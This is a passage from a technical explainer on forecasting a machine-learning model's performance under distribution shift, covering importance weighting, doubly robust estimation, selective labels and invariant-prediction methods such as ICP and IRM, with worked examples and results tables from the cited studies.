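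Kaur and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training models to withstand shifts. They distinguish four ways an irrelevant attribute, such as a digit's colour, can relate to the label: the two are unrelated, the label causes the attribute, they share a cause, or they are linked by how the data were selected. Many training methods force the features a model uses to be independent of such an attribute, either overall or among examples with the same label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence rule is correct for all four relations. They also show that when the causes of the label differ in frequency between data sources, the last three relations can't be distinguished from the data alone, so someone has to specify which one applies. In a test on digits whose colour and rotation both shifted, standard training and three methods with fixed rules scored between 24% and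 40%. Choosing the rule from the causal diagram raised the score to 54%, only slightly better than guessing between two classes.

### When outcomes and a few features change together

If a new disease variant raises infection rates mainly among older people, both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes a compromise called sparse joint shift. The label and a few features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few, stays the same.

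If age is the only such feature, label shift holds within each age group, and a forecaster who knew this could repeat the calculation above separately for younger and older people. Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, can be used without knowing which features shifted. It searches for weights on the labelled evaluation cases that reproduce the deployment inputs, with the weights depending only on the label and a few features. These weights are unique if the remaining features still distinguish the classes well enough, meaning that their distributions for the different classes are linearly independent. This can fail if too many features shift, because there may be none left to compare.

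A simulation of the variant used Israeli COVID-19 test data. The positive rate was 40% in both age groups at first, then rose to 80% for older people and 50% for younger ones. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, a method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

That simulation satisfied the assumption by design, so data from different states and years are a harder test. Chen and colleagues tried two versions of SEES on three such data sets. The figures are root mean square errors in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points:

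| Data set | SEES, two versions | Assuming label shift | Assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, across states | 2.9 and 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, across states | 1.9 and 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, across years | 1.7 and 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The gains are smaller than in the simulation, and on the insurance data one version of SEES did slightly worse than the method that assumes label shift. SEES also does slightly worse than that method when only the labels change, and its errors tend to grow as more features shift.

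*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) gives another condition under which the answer is unique. It also notes that a pure label shift counts as a sparse joint shift for any set of features, so the features a method picks out need not be ones that changed. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) considers shifts that multiply the frequency of each input–label pair by one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the label. This looks like a natural way to combine covariate and label shift, but the answer may not be unique without deployment labels or further assumptions.

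### When the recording of the data changes

Inputs can also change when the world stays the same, because a company's software starts to record it differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies three kinds of fault: missing values, out-of-date values, and changes to the rule that converts source data into features. In each case, the relation between a customer's true characteristics and the outcome can stay stable while the relation between the recorded characteristics and the outcome changes.

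One example is a music streaming service that predicts churn, meaning which users will stop renewing their subscriptions. Users who listen less are more likely to leave. If recorded listening falls, users may really be listening less, or the join that matches users to their listening records may have failed and filled in zeros for people who still listen as much as before.

A simplified version shows why these need opposite corrections. Suppose 10% of users are inactive, and 80% of inactive users leave, compared with 5% of active users. The model predicts that a user will leave whenever their recorded activity is zero. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted leavers who do leave) with recall (the share of leavers it correctly predicts), is 0.71. In deployment, 55% of users have zero recorded activity.

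If those users are inactive, most of them will leave. Precision is unchanged and recall increases, so F1 rises to 0.87. If instead a failed join has zeroed the records of half of all users at random, the recorded inputs are identical, but most of the flagged users are active and will stay. Precision falls to 19% and F1 to 0.30.

Leest and colleagues ran the experiment on real subscription data with simulated changes. To imitate a change in behaviour, they drew more users with low activity. To imitate a failed join, they set the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows. A third scenario combined both. They then compared three ways to estimate the model's F1 score without deployment labels:

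- assuming no change, which reuses the evaluation score;
- importance weighting, which counts evaluation cases more heavily if their recorded inputs have become more common, and assumes that the outcome given the recorded input is stable;
- optimal transport, which pairs deployment records with similar labelled evaluation records and carries over the labels, and so assumes that the features moved while the outcomes stayed put.

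The table gives the mean absolute error in F1 over 30 draws:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption matched the change, but did worse than no correction when faced with the wrong kind of change. When both changes occurred, the uncorrected evaluation score was the most accurate forecast, perhaps because the two effects partly cancelled out, as they would in the simplified version. Its error depends on the sizes of the two changes, so the small error here is no reason to trust the uncorrected score in general.

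The proposed remedy is to identify the software fault and reproduce it in the labelled evaluation data. If the forecaster finds from the logs that a join failed for half of all users, they break the same share of the evaluation records in the same way. They then reweight the records to match the new population, using only features that the fault didn't touch, and score the model on the result. In a larger test on later periods of the churn data, with values deliberately removed, this method gave an average F1 error of 0.068, compared with 0.112 for assuming no change, 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. The combined method also had the lowest error in most of the other comparisons. One exception was F1 on loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change was slightly better.

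These tests favoured the method because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and assumed that a company would identify them correctly. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the combined estimate missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop occurred even without the added faults. It came as the churn rate nearly doubled, and the method's corrections did not reproduce that change in churn.

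### What unlabelled inputs can rule out

Without deployment labels, a forecaster can still check some assumptions against the deployment inputs, but several of the most common ones are consistent with any inputs and so can't be tested this way.

| What stays the same | What the forecaster can compute | Can deployment inputs contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y\|X) | Risk of any model, from the new input mix | No, given overlap |
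| m(x) | Risk of this model, from the new input mix | No, given overlap |
| Average loss in each group | Risk of this model, from the new group shares | No |
| Accuracy at each confidence level | Accuracy of this model, from its new confidence levels | No |
| P(X\|Y) | New outcome frequencies, then risk of any model | Sometimes |
| The remaining features, given the label and a few others | New joint frequencies, then risk of any model | Sometimes |

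Deployment inputs alone cannot disprove the assumptions in the first four rows, because the forecaster can apply the old loss rates to any new inputs without contradiction. The inputs can at most be a reason to doubt an assumption, for example if "hard" inputs in deployment look nothing like those in the evaluation.

Label shift is easier to refute because it requires the deployment inputs to be a mixture of the old positives and the old negatives. The diagnostic model flags 2% of negatives and 70% of positives, so no mixture could make it flag 80% of cases. Any rate between 2% and 70% fits some mixture, so the 15.6% flag rate alone doesn't test the assumption. For a stronger test, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the evaluation cases to the estimated outcome frequencies and comparing their features with those of the deployment inputs. If ages or symptoms differ by more than sampling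 error, P(X|Y) has changed. If they match, label shift is still unproven, because the same inputs are also consistent with covariate shift.

Changes in how inputs are recorded are the easiest to check, because the evidence can come from sources other than the inputs. In the churn example, a log of failed joins can show whether a fall in recorded listening is real or the result of a software fault. But finding out whether users who really have stopped listening still leave at the old rate requires data on their later renewals.

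## How is performance forecast when only the mix of inputs changes?

If only the mix of inputs changes, a forecaster can estimate deployment risk by giving more weight to evaluation cases that resemble what users will send, much as pollsters adjust their results when respondents are older than the electorate. The arithmetic is simple with two kinds of input, but the estimate can be much more uncertain than the size of the test set suggests. With many features, the forecaster also has to estimate the weights.

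### Two formulas for the same risk

Multiplying and dividing each term of the deployment risk by p(x) turns it into an average over evaluation inputs:

E_Q[loss] = Σ q(x) · m(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · m(x) = E_P[w(X) · loss]

Here w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight, or how many times more frequent an input is in deployment than in evaluation. The first step uses the values of m(x) from the evaluation, so it requires m(x) to be stable. A fault like the failed join in the churn example would violate this requirement. The second step divides by p(x), so it requires overlap.

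Each side of the equation suggests an estimator, and Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, describe both:

- **Weighting.** Multiply the loss on each evaluation case by its weight, then take the average.
- **Modelling the conditional loss.** Use the evaluation cases to fit a second model, m̂(x), that predicts the loss from the input. Apply it to the deployment inputs and average its predictions.

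With only easy and hard inputs, the two estimators are the same calculation. They differ when inputs have many features, because weighting then depends on a good model of the weights, while the other estimator depends on a good model of the loss.

### The forecast from 1,000 test cases

Suppose the developers in the running example have 1,000 evaluation cases, 900 easy and 100 hard. The model gets 855 of the easy cases and 60 of the hard ones right. Deployment inputs are 60% easy and 40% hard.

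Weight of an easy case: 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667

Weight of a hard case: 0.4 / 0.1 = 4

Forecast accuracy: (0.667 × 855 + 4 × 60) / 1,000 = 81%

The forecast relies heavily on a few cases. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (900 × 0.667² + 100 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500

By this measure, the 1,000 evaluation cases are worth about 500 cases from deployment itself. But the formula uses only the weights and ignores how much the losses vary. Adding up the variance from each group gives a more exact answer:

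Easy cases: 0.6² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 900 = 0.000019

Hard cases: 0.4² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 = 0.000384

The total variance is 0.000403, so the standard error is 2.0 points and the 95% margin is about 3.9 points either way. Testing the model on roughly 380 labelled deployment cases would give the same precision. This is fewer than the 500 calculated from the weights alone, because the heavily weighted cases also have the most variable outcomes. The margin on the original test score of 91.5% was 1.7 points. Estimating the 40% share from a limited sample of deployment inputs would add more error.

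The 100 hard cases account for 95% of the variance. Testing another 900 easy cases would barely change the margin, while another 100 hard cases would cut it to 2.8 points.

### Choosing test cases before the mix is known

Developers who expect the mix to change, but don't know how, can therefore evaluate on a larger share of rare inputs than the current mix contains. The table compares two evaluation sets of 1,000 cases each. It gives the forecast's 95% margin of error in percentage points, assuming the deployment mix is known when the forecast is made.

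| Hard inputs in deployment | 900 easy, 100 hard | 500 easy, 500 hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 9.6 | 4.3 |

The balanced set gives a slightly less precise forecast if the mix stays at 90/10 and one about twice as precise if hard inputs become common. The developers have to record which group each case belongs to and reweight the results, because the raw score of 77.5% is not a forecast for any of these deployments. They also have to choose the groups in advance, because a set balanced between easy and hard inputs may still contain very few long documents or questions in Portuguese, and a forecast for a deployment full of them would be as imprecise as before.

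### Combining the two estimators

Morrison and colleagues recommend a third estimator that uses both the weights and the model of the loss:

forecast risk = average of m̂(x) over deployment inputs + average of ŵ(x) · (loss − m̂(x)) over evaluation cases

The first term is the forecast from the loss model. The second term uses evaluation cases to correct it, by measuring how far the actual losses were from the predicted ones and weighting the differences towards the inputs that matter in deployment. (The hats mark estimates.)

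The estimator is called doubly robust because either m̂ or ŵ can be wrong as long as the other is right. If m̂ is right, the differences average to zero for every kind of input, so it doesn't matter how they are weighted. If ŵ is right, the second term equals the average error of m̂ on deployment inputs, which is exactly what the first term needs. In general, leaving aside sampling error, the error in the forecast is

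E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) · (m(X) − m̂(X))]

which is zero if either factor is zero everywhere.

In the running example, suppose a poor loss model predicts the overall error rate of 8.5% for every input. The first term is then 8.5%. With the correct weights, the second term is 0.9 × 0.667 × (0.05 − 0.085) + 0.1 × 4 × (0.40 − 0.085) = 10.5%, and the total is the correct 19%. Now suppose instead that each weight is halfway between 1 and its true value, and each predicted loss is halfway between 8.5% and its true value. Either simple estimator then gives 13.75%, which is 5.25 points too low. The combined estimator gives 16.4%, which is too low by about half as much.

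This property also makes flexible machine learning models practical for both parts. Such models often converge slowly, and a simple estimator built on one of them does too, which invalidates the usual confidence intervals. In the combined estimator, the error contributed by the models depends on the product of their individual errors. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), and ordinary sampling error dominates in large samples. The forecaster should fit the two models on different data from those used in the final average, because a flexible model can otherwise fit the noise in the same cases it is meant to correct.

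Morrison and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts lung cancer diagnoses. The labelled data came from a screening trial, and a national health survey supplied the characteristics of the Americans eligible for screening. The forecast depended on m(x) being the same in the trial and the wider population. If m(x) differs, double robustness does not help, because the weights and the loss model both rely on losses measured in the trial.

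### Estimating the weights

A forecaster could estimate p(x) and q(x) separately and divide one by the other, but estimating a density is difficult even with a moderate number of features. The usual alternative is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from evaluation inputs. If h(x) is its estimated probability that an input came from deployment, and the training data contained n_P evaluation inputs and n_Q deployment inputs, Bayes' rule gives

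w(x) = (n_P / n_Q) · h(x) / (1 − h(x))

In the running example, 1,000 evaluation inputs would include 100 hard ones, and 1,000 deployment inputs would include 400. A good classifier would therefore give each hard input a 0.8 probability of coming from deployment, and the ratio 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 is the weight calculated above.

The classifier makes the weights easier to estimate, but even the correct weights can leave too little data. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve, independently of the others, and its mean moves by half a standard deviation in deployment. The effective sample size of 10,000 evaluation cases is then about 7,800 with one feature but only about 67 with 20, because few evaluation cases look like deployment inputs on all 20 features at once.

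Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, reduce the noise by using the weights to recalibrate the model's confidence scores. Their method, PAPE, has three steps:

1. Train the classifier described above and calculate a weight for each evaluation case.
2. Using the weighted cases, estimate how often the outcome is positive at each of the model's scores.
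3. Look up this frequency for every deployment score, convert it into a chance that the model's answer is right, and average.

For accuracy and other metrics that average over cases, they prove that the forecast's error is at most the average calibration error that remains in deployment after step 2.

The test of PAPE used US census data from 2015 to 2018, with five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states and five types of model. The models were trained on data from 2015. Data from 2016 served as evaluation data, and data from 2017 and 2018 served as deployment data, in batches of 2,000 cases. After exclusions, 959 combinations of data set and model remained. The table gives the average error of each forecast, measured in standard errors of the model's score on 2,000 cases. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

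| Forecast | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted test score | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Recalibration without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Some of this error is unavoidable, because a batch of 2,000 gives a noisy measure of performance. Białek and colleagues calculate that the unadjusted score would have an average error of about 0.8 even if performance were stable. So weighting removed most of the avoidable error, and PAPE improved on it only slightly. When performance changed by less than two standard errors, the unadjusted score was accurate enough. Three of the four authors work at NannyML, which makes model-monitoring software. The authors say the method works best on data with few features. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) presents a method for data in which only a few features shift, and reports lower estimation errors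 than SEES and classifier-based weighting in its own tests with linear models.

### Weights based on human knowledge

A classifier trained to separate old from new inputs will use any difference between them, including those that don't affect the model's performance. Suppose all the evaluation inputs came from desktop computers, all the deployment inputs come from phones, and the device has no effect on accuracy. If the device is one of the recorded features, no evaluation input could have come from deployment, so every weight is zero and so is the weighted accuracy. Dropping the device from the features would solve the problem, but the forecaster has to know that the device is irrelevant.

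In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), users write short rules, called slicing functions, that sort inputs by properties the users think have shifted and affect performance. A rule might check whether a review contains the word "not" or whether an image is tagged as blurry. The method calculates weights from these properties alone. Users can also state how reliable each rule is, and the method adjusts the weights accordingly.

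The rules reduce the forecast's variance but bias it if they don't account for a relevant change, such as the shift from tables to long documents within the "hard" group.

In one test, a model classified photographs of faces as male or female. Blurry images made up 1% of the evaluation data and 30% of the deployment data, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. With a single rule for blurriness, Mandoline's average error in estimating deployment accuracy was 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for classifier-based weighting. On a task of detecting toxic comments, where the mix of social groups mentioned in the comments changed, classifier-based weighting did better, with an error of 0.03 points against Mandoline's 0.12.

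A harder test used eight language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The evaluation sentences came from one genre and the deployment sentences from several. Mandoline's rules recorded only each model's answer and its uncertainty. Mandoline's average error was 3.6 points, compared with 5.5 for classifier-based weighting and 6.2 for the unadjusted score. Its largest error on any model was 5.9 points, compared with 17.9 for classifier-based weighting.

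The choice of rules can matter more than the choice of method. In another experiment, Chen, Goel and colleagues used deployment data consisting of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. The second sentence followed from the first in more than 98% of such pairs in the original evaluation data, but in only half of them in deployment. The researchers moved 1% of the deployment data into the evaluation set so that there were examples to reweight. A rule for word overlap alone left an error of 16.9 points. Adding three more rules reduced the error to 5.9, and including the classifier's weights as a fifth rule reduced it to 0.6. A forecaster without deployment outcomes would have five different forecasts and no direct way to tell which was best.

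### When overlap fails

If some deployment inputs have no counterpart in the evaluation data, reweighting cannot account for them. Correct weights average 1 over the evaluation distribution when it covers every kind of deployment input, so an average of 0.9 means that 10% of deployment inputs are of kinds that never occur in evaluation. Forecasters often rescale the weights to average 1, which makes the forecast less noisy but hides this shortfall.

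When the evaluation doesn't cover some deployment inputs, a forecaster can give a range. Suppose the weighted forecast is 81% accuracy on the 90% of deployment inputs that the evaluation covers. Accuracy on the other 10% could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so overall accuracy would be between 72.9% and 82.9%.

Modelling the conditional loss gives a single number even without overlap, because m̂(x) returns a prediction for any input, but that prediction is an extrapolation. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2023) reports simulations in which classifiers favoured the regions where training inputs were dense. With four features, their performance fell by more than 25% in most cases, even though P(Y|X) never changed. A model of the loss is itself trained on evaluation inputs, so it may fail in the same regions.

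Overlap can technically hold and still be of little practical use. In one simulation, Bayram and Ahmed move the mean of one feature by three standard deviations. Every input remains possible under both distributions, but with 20,000 evaluation cases the theoretical effective sample size is between two and three. Capping large weights makes weighted forecasts more stable but pulls them back towards the test score. In the running example, capping the weights at 2 and rescaling them gives a forecast of 86%, about halfway between the test score of 91.5% and the correct 81%.

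### When outcomes are recorded only for some cases

The calculations so far assume that every evaluation case has an outcome. Ulichney and Coston drop that assumption to allow for selective labels, like those of the bank's approved borrowers. Besides a stable P(Y|X), their forecast relies on three assumptions:

- Among evaluation cases with the same x, whether someone recorded the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome was.

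- Every kind of evaluation case had some minimum chance of having its outcome recorded.
- There is an upper limit on the importance weights, which also implies overlap.

The weighted formula must then give each recorded loss a weight of w(x)/π(x) instead of w(x), where π(x) is the chance that someone recorded the outcome of an evaluation case with input x. Unrecorded cases count as zero.

Suppose graders scored 80% of the easy cases in the running example but only 20% of the hard ones, leaving 720 easy and 20 hard cases. Applying the original weights of 0.667 and 4 to the scored cases, then rescaling the weights, gives a forecast of 90%. Dividing each original weight by the chance that a case of its type was scored raises the weights to 0.833 and 20 and restores the forecast of 81%. But that forecast now depends on only 20 hard cases, so its margin is 8.6 points.

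Ulichney and Coston use this combined weight in a doubly robust estimator. The estimator averages the loss predicted by a model over the deployment inputs, then corrects that average using the weighted differences between actual and predicted loss on the recorded cases, as in the formula above.

They tested it on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. The model came from a hospital whose patients were close to the database's average in age and ethnicity, with 1,095 patients for training and 730 for evaluation. They forecast its performance at three hospitals with different mixes of patients, using samples of 1,829, 2,120 and 1,049. The first experiment used real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes and the decisions to record them, so that the correct answer was known. About 30% of outcomes in the evaluation hospital were recorded,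 and the chance of recording depended increasingly on age.

The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, but a method that ignored selective recording had similar total error at one, and a method that ignored the shift did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was most accurate overall.

The comparison may understate how well methods for covariate shift can perform. The version tested calculated its weights by comparing deployment inputs with all evaluation inputs, recorded or not. Comparing them with only the recorded cases would have given the same combined weights up to a constant, because under the first assumption those cases are an evaluation sample with a different mix. In the running example, this means reweighting the recorded cases from 97% easy and 3% hard to 60% easy and 40% hard, which again gives 81%.

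A second experiment used real outcomes from four laboratory measurements, including BNP, a marker of heart strain. These outcomes were known only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For BNP at two of the hospitals, and for low blood oxygen at one, ignoring the shift gave a much lower estimate of the model's error than correcting for it. The untested patients had no results, so the true error was unknown and the experiment could not show which estimate was right.

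Ulichney and Coston also broke the assumptions one at a time in simulated data. When the evaluation data had no outcomes for an extreme group of inputs, the combined estimator stayed unbiased, perhaps because few deployment inputs fell in that group. It also had the smallest error when more deployment inputs came from a region that was rare in the evaluation data. But every method became increasingly biased when P(Y|X) changed, or when a hidden factor influenced both the outcome and whether it was recorded.

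A hidden factor of this kind could arise with a chatbot whose graders mostly see answers that users complained about. Suppose the chatbot answers 60% of hard inputs correctly, and graders see 30% of its wrong answers to those inputs but only 10% of its right ones. Of 100 hard cases, they would score 12 wrong answers and 6 right ones, and estimate accuracy on hard inputs at 33%. The forecast for deployment would then be 70% instead of 81%, and the error would not be detectable from the recorded data.

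## Can comparing several past environments show which relations will last?

Comparing past environments can show that a relation has already changed, but not that it will last. An environment is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a year. If a model got 60% of hard inputs right at each of five very different hospitals, a forecaster has some reason to expect 60% at a sixth, which a single test set would not provide. Researchers have several methods for finding stable relations across environments, but most are meant for training new models. A forecaster usually has to work with a finished model, which may rely on relations that won't last.

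### Two predictors of one outcome

Suppose an outcome Y has a cause X1 and an effect X2:

Y = X1 + noise with variance 1

X2 = Y + noise with variance v

X2 could be a reading of Y from an instrument whose precision, v, differs between environments. v is 0.1 in past environment A and 0.3 in past environment B. One model predicts Y with X1 and another with X2. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from A and B would produce a third model, which predicts X1/6 + 5·X2/6. The table gives each model's mean squared error.

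| Prediction | A (v = 0.1) | B (v = 0.3) | New: v = 4 | New: v = 0.3, noise in Y has variance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| X1/6 + 5·X2/6 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2.81 | 0.26 |

If the instrument gets much worse (v = 4), past error is a good forecast only for the X1 model. The other two did much better on past data, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have chosen one of them.

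In the last column, the instrument is as precise as in B, but the noise in Y has doubled. The best prediction of Y from X1 is still X1, but its error is now 2. The X2 model's error doesn't change, because it comes only from the instrument's noise.

The X1 model therefore has predictor invariance in all four environments, meaning that the same prediction rule is best for its features in each one. It is risk-invariant only if the noise in Y also stays the same, just as the error on house prices depended on how much those prices varied.

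Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a similar example in which the noise in Y has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The error of their invariant predictor therefore doubles from the first training environment to the second. They allow this deliberately because the amount of noise doesn't affect which prediction is best.

### Testing every set of features

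Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, propose a procedure called invariant causal prediction:

1. For every set of features, including the empty set, test whether the relation between those features and Y is the same in all environments.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Report the features that belong to all the sets kept.

In the faster of the two tests, the analyst fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment.

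To apply this to the example, suppose X1 has variance 1 in A and 2 in B. With plenty of data, the test gives these results:

| Features | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | Rejected |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| X2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | Rejected |
| X1 and X2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | Rejected |

The procedure reports X1. If some set of features has an invariant relation to Y, the chance that the procedure reports any feature outside that set is at most 5%. This is because a test at the 5% level keeps the set with at least 95% probability, and whenever it does, the reported features must belong to the set, since the procedure reports only features common to all the kept sets.

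The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between environments, but the theory requires that nothing changes how Y arises from its direct causes. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden factor influences both Y and the features.

The procedure often reports no features. If X1 had the same variance in A and B, so would Y, and the test would keep the empty set. Step 3 could then report nothing, because no feature belongs to the empty set. This caution is reasonable in a search for causes, where a false claim is harmful, but it doesn't suit forecasting. A forecaster needs a set of features with a stable relation to the outcome, and any set kept in step 2 meets that need. The features common to all those sets may not.

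*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) applies this approach to real data, predicting how long seriously ill hospital patients survive and using the number of other illnesses a patient has as the environment. The relation between survival and the full set of predictors changed with that number. Every set that passed the test contained age and cancer status, which makes both plausible causes of survival time. This result does not establish that a model using only age and cancer status would have the same error in every group.

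With p features there are 2^p sets of features to test, over a million for 20 features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the accept-or-reject decision with a probability for each set. For every case, the method divides the outcome's probability under one distribution fitted to all environments by its probability under a distribution fitted to that case's environment. These ratios stay close to 1 if the relation is the same in every environment, and their product determines how much the data support the set.

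The Bayesian method helps when data are limited. With 50 cases from each of A and B, a test would usually miss the difference between variances of 2 and 3, so invariant causal prediction would keep the empty set and report no variables. With equal prior probabilities, and ignoring error in the fitted distributions, the Bayesian method would typically give a probability of about 73% to X1 alone, 27% to the empty set, and almost none to the sets that include X2. Wu and colleagues prove that, if there is a unique invariant set, the probability concentrates on it as data accumulate, and faster when the environments differ more. They also give an approximation that avoids checking every set, and applied it to a gene study with 6,169 features.

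Collecting more cases doesn't help if the past environments are too alike. If v had been 0.1 in both A and B, the relation between Y and the pair X1 and X2 would have been the same in both, and either method would have accepted it. A model trained on both features would have had an error of 0.09 in the past and 3.3 once v rose to 4.

### Training a model to ignore unstable relations

Testing sets of features makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel has a stable relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of learning to tell cows from camels in two environments, where 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other stand on green pasture. Cows are strongly linked to grass in both, but the strength of the link varies, which suggests that the model shouldn't rely on grass.

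Their method, invariant risk minimization, splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a final step w, which turns those features into a prediction. Writing R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is:

minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best final step for Φ in every past environment

This is hard to solve, so in practice they fix w at 1 and add a penalty:

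minimize Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if scaling all the model's predictions slightly up or down would not reduce its error in that environment. The X1 model's slope is zero in both A and B. The X2 model's slope is 2v, or 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, because shrinking its predictions slightly would reduce its error, and would do so more in B. Squaring and adding these slopes gives a penalty of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. The total score is 2 for X1 and 0.4 + 0.4λ for X2, so the method selects X1 over X2 when λ is above 4.

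Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the risks themselves. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) explains that the method takes weighted sums of the past risks, with weights that add up to 1, some of which can be negative. It trains the model to do well under the worst weights within a chosen limit. For the X2 model, a weight of 4.5 on B and −3.5 on A gives a risk of 1, the same as for X1. Reaching the new environment with v = 4 takes weights of 19.5 and −18.5. The method therefore guards against differences between past environments growing larger in the same direction, but only up to the developer's limit. A simpler version adds the variance of the past risks to the objective.

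Risk extrapolation rewards equal risks, so it comes closer to what a forecaster wants, but this has a drawback for the developer. If the noise in Y had differed between A and B, the X1 model would also have had unequal risks, and the method would have penalized it for noise that no model using X1 could remove.

Anchor regression, a method for linear models, guards against shifts in averages. It minimizes the variance of the model's errors within environments plus γ times the variance of the mean error between environments. Under its linear assumptions, this sum is the model's worst mean squared error if the mean shifts seen in the past grow by up to a factor of √γ. A forecaster can therefore calculate this worst-case error for a finished linear model. Suppose the errors have variance 1 within each of two equally large environments, and means of +0.2 and −0.2. With γ = 25, which allows shifts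 five times as large, the worst-case error is 1 + 25 × 0.04 = 2. In the X1/X2 example, the errors average zero in every environment, so anchor regression would detect no difference between A and B.

Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, train forests of decision trees to minimize the largest risk in any past environment. In a simulation with three environments, their predictor was closer to the ideal one than an ordinary forest was, with a mean integrated squared error of 2.25 rather than 6.97. The guarantee behind the method also applies to finished models, because any model's risk on a mixture of past environments is at most its largest risk in any one of them. The X2 model, for example, would have an error of at most 0.3 on any mixture of A and B. This bound doesn't cover an environment with v = 4, which is not a mixture of those two.

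With squared error, one very noisy environment can dominate training. Freni and colleagues therefore also offer a version that minimizes regret, the amount by which a model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error in that environment. A bound on regret does not bound the error, because the error also includes the environment's noise.

### How many environments are enough?

Two environments are too few for invariant risk minimization to solve even the X1/X2 example. A model that predicts (10·X2 − 5·X1)/9 has an error of 0.33 in A and 0.78 in B, and its penalty is zero because no rescaling would improve it in either. The method therefore selects it over the X1 model however large λ is. In an environment where v = 4 and X1 has variance 1, its error is 5.1. Adding a third past environment, with v = 0.2 and the same variance of X1 as in A, would give the model a nonzero penalty, since rescaling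 would improve it there.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, the number of separate features it keeps), about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments are enough. For the example, with two inputs and one feature, that is 3 environments. With 100 inputs, it is 199 if the model keeps one feature and 100 if it keeps ten. They call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They were unable to prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

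*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in a linear model of classification, the method needs more environments than there are features whose relation to the label varies. Otherwise, it can return a classifier that relies on those features. For nonlinear models, the paper shows that a classifier can come very close to satisfying the method's objective on past data and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on sufficiently different data.

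Yoshida and Slavakis found a related weakness in the practical version of the method. They prove that a model with a low enough training loss must also have a small penalty. A large neural network can often fit its training data almost perfectly using misleading features, such as the grass behind the cows, and the penalty then does little to discourage this. Their version, which applies the idea of risk extrapolation to the penalty, outperformed other variants in their tests on simulated data and four image data sets.

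Independent evidence for these methods is weak. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed invariant risk minimization, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare such methods under the same conditions. Yoshida and Slavakis cite its results as evidence that these methods often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training. So knowing that a model was trained for invariance gives a forecaster little reason to assume that its past error will last.

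### Are causal features more stable in practice?

Causal reasoning gives grounds to expect relations like the one between X1 and Y to outlast relations like the one between Y and X2. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome, trained some models on those features alone and others on all available features, and compared the models' accuracy in the original domain and in a new one.

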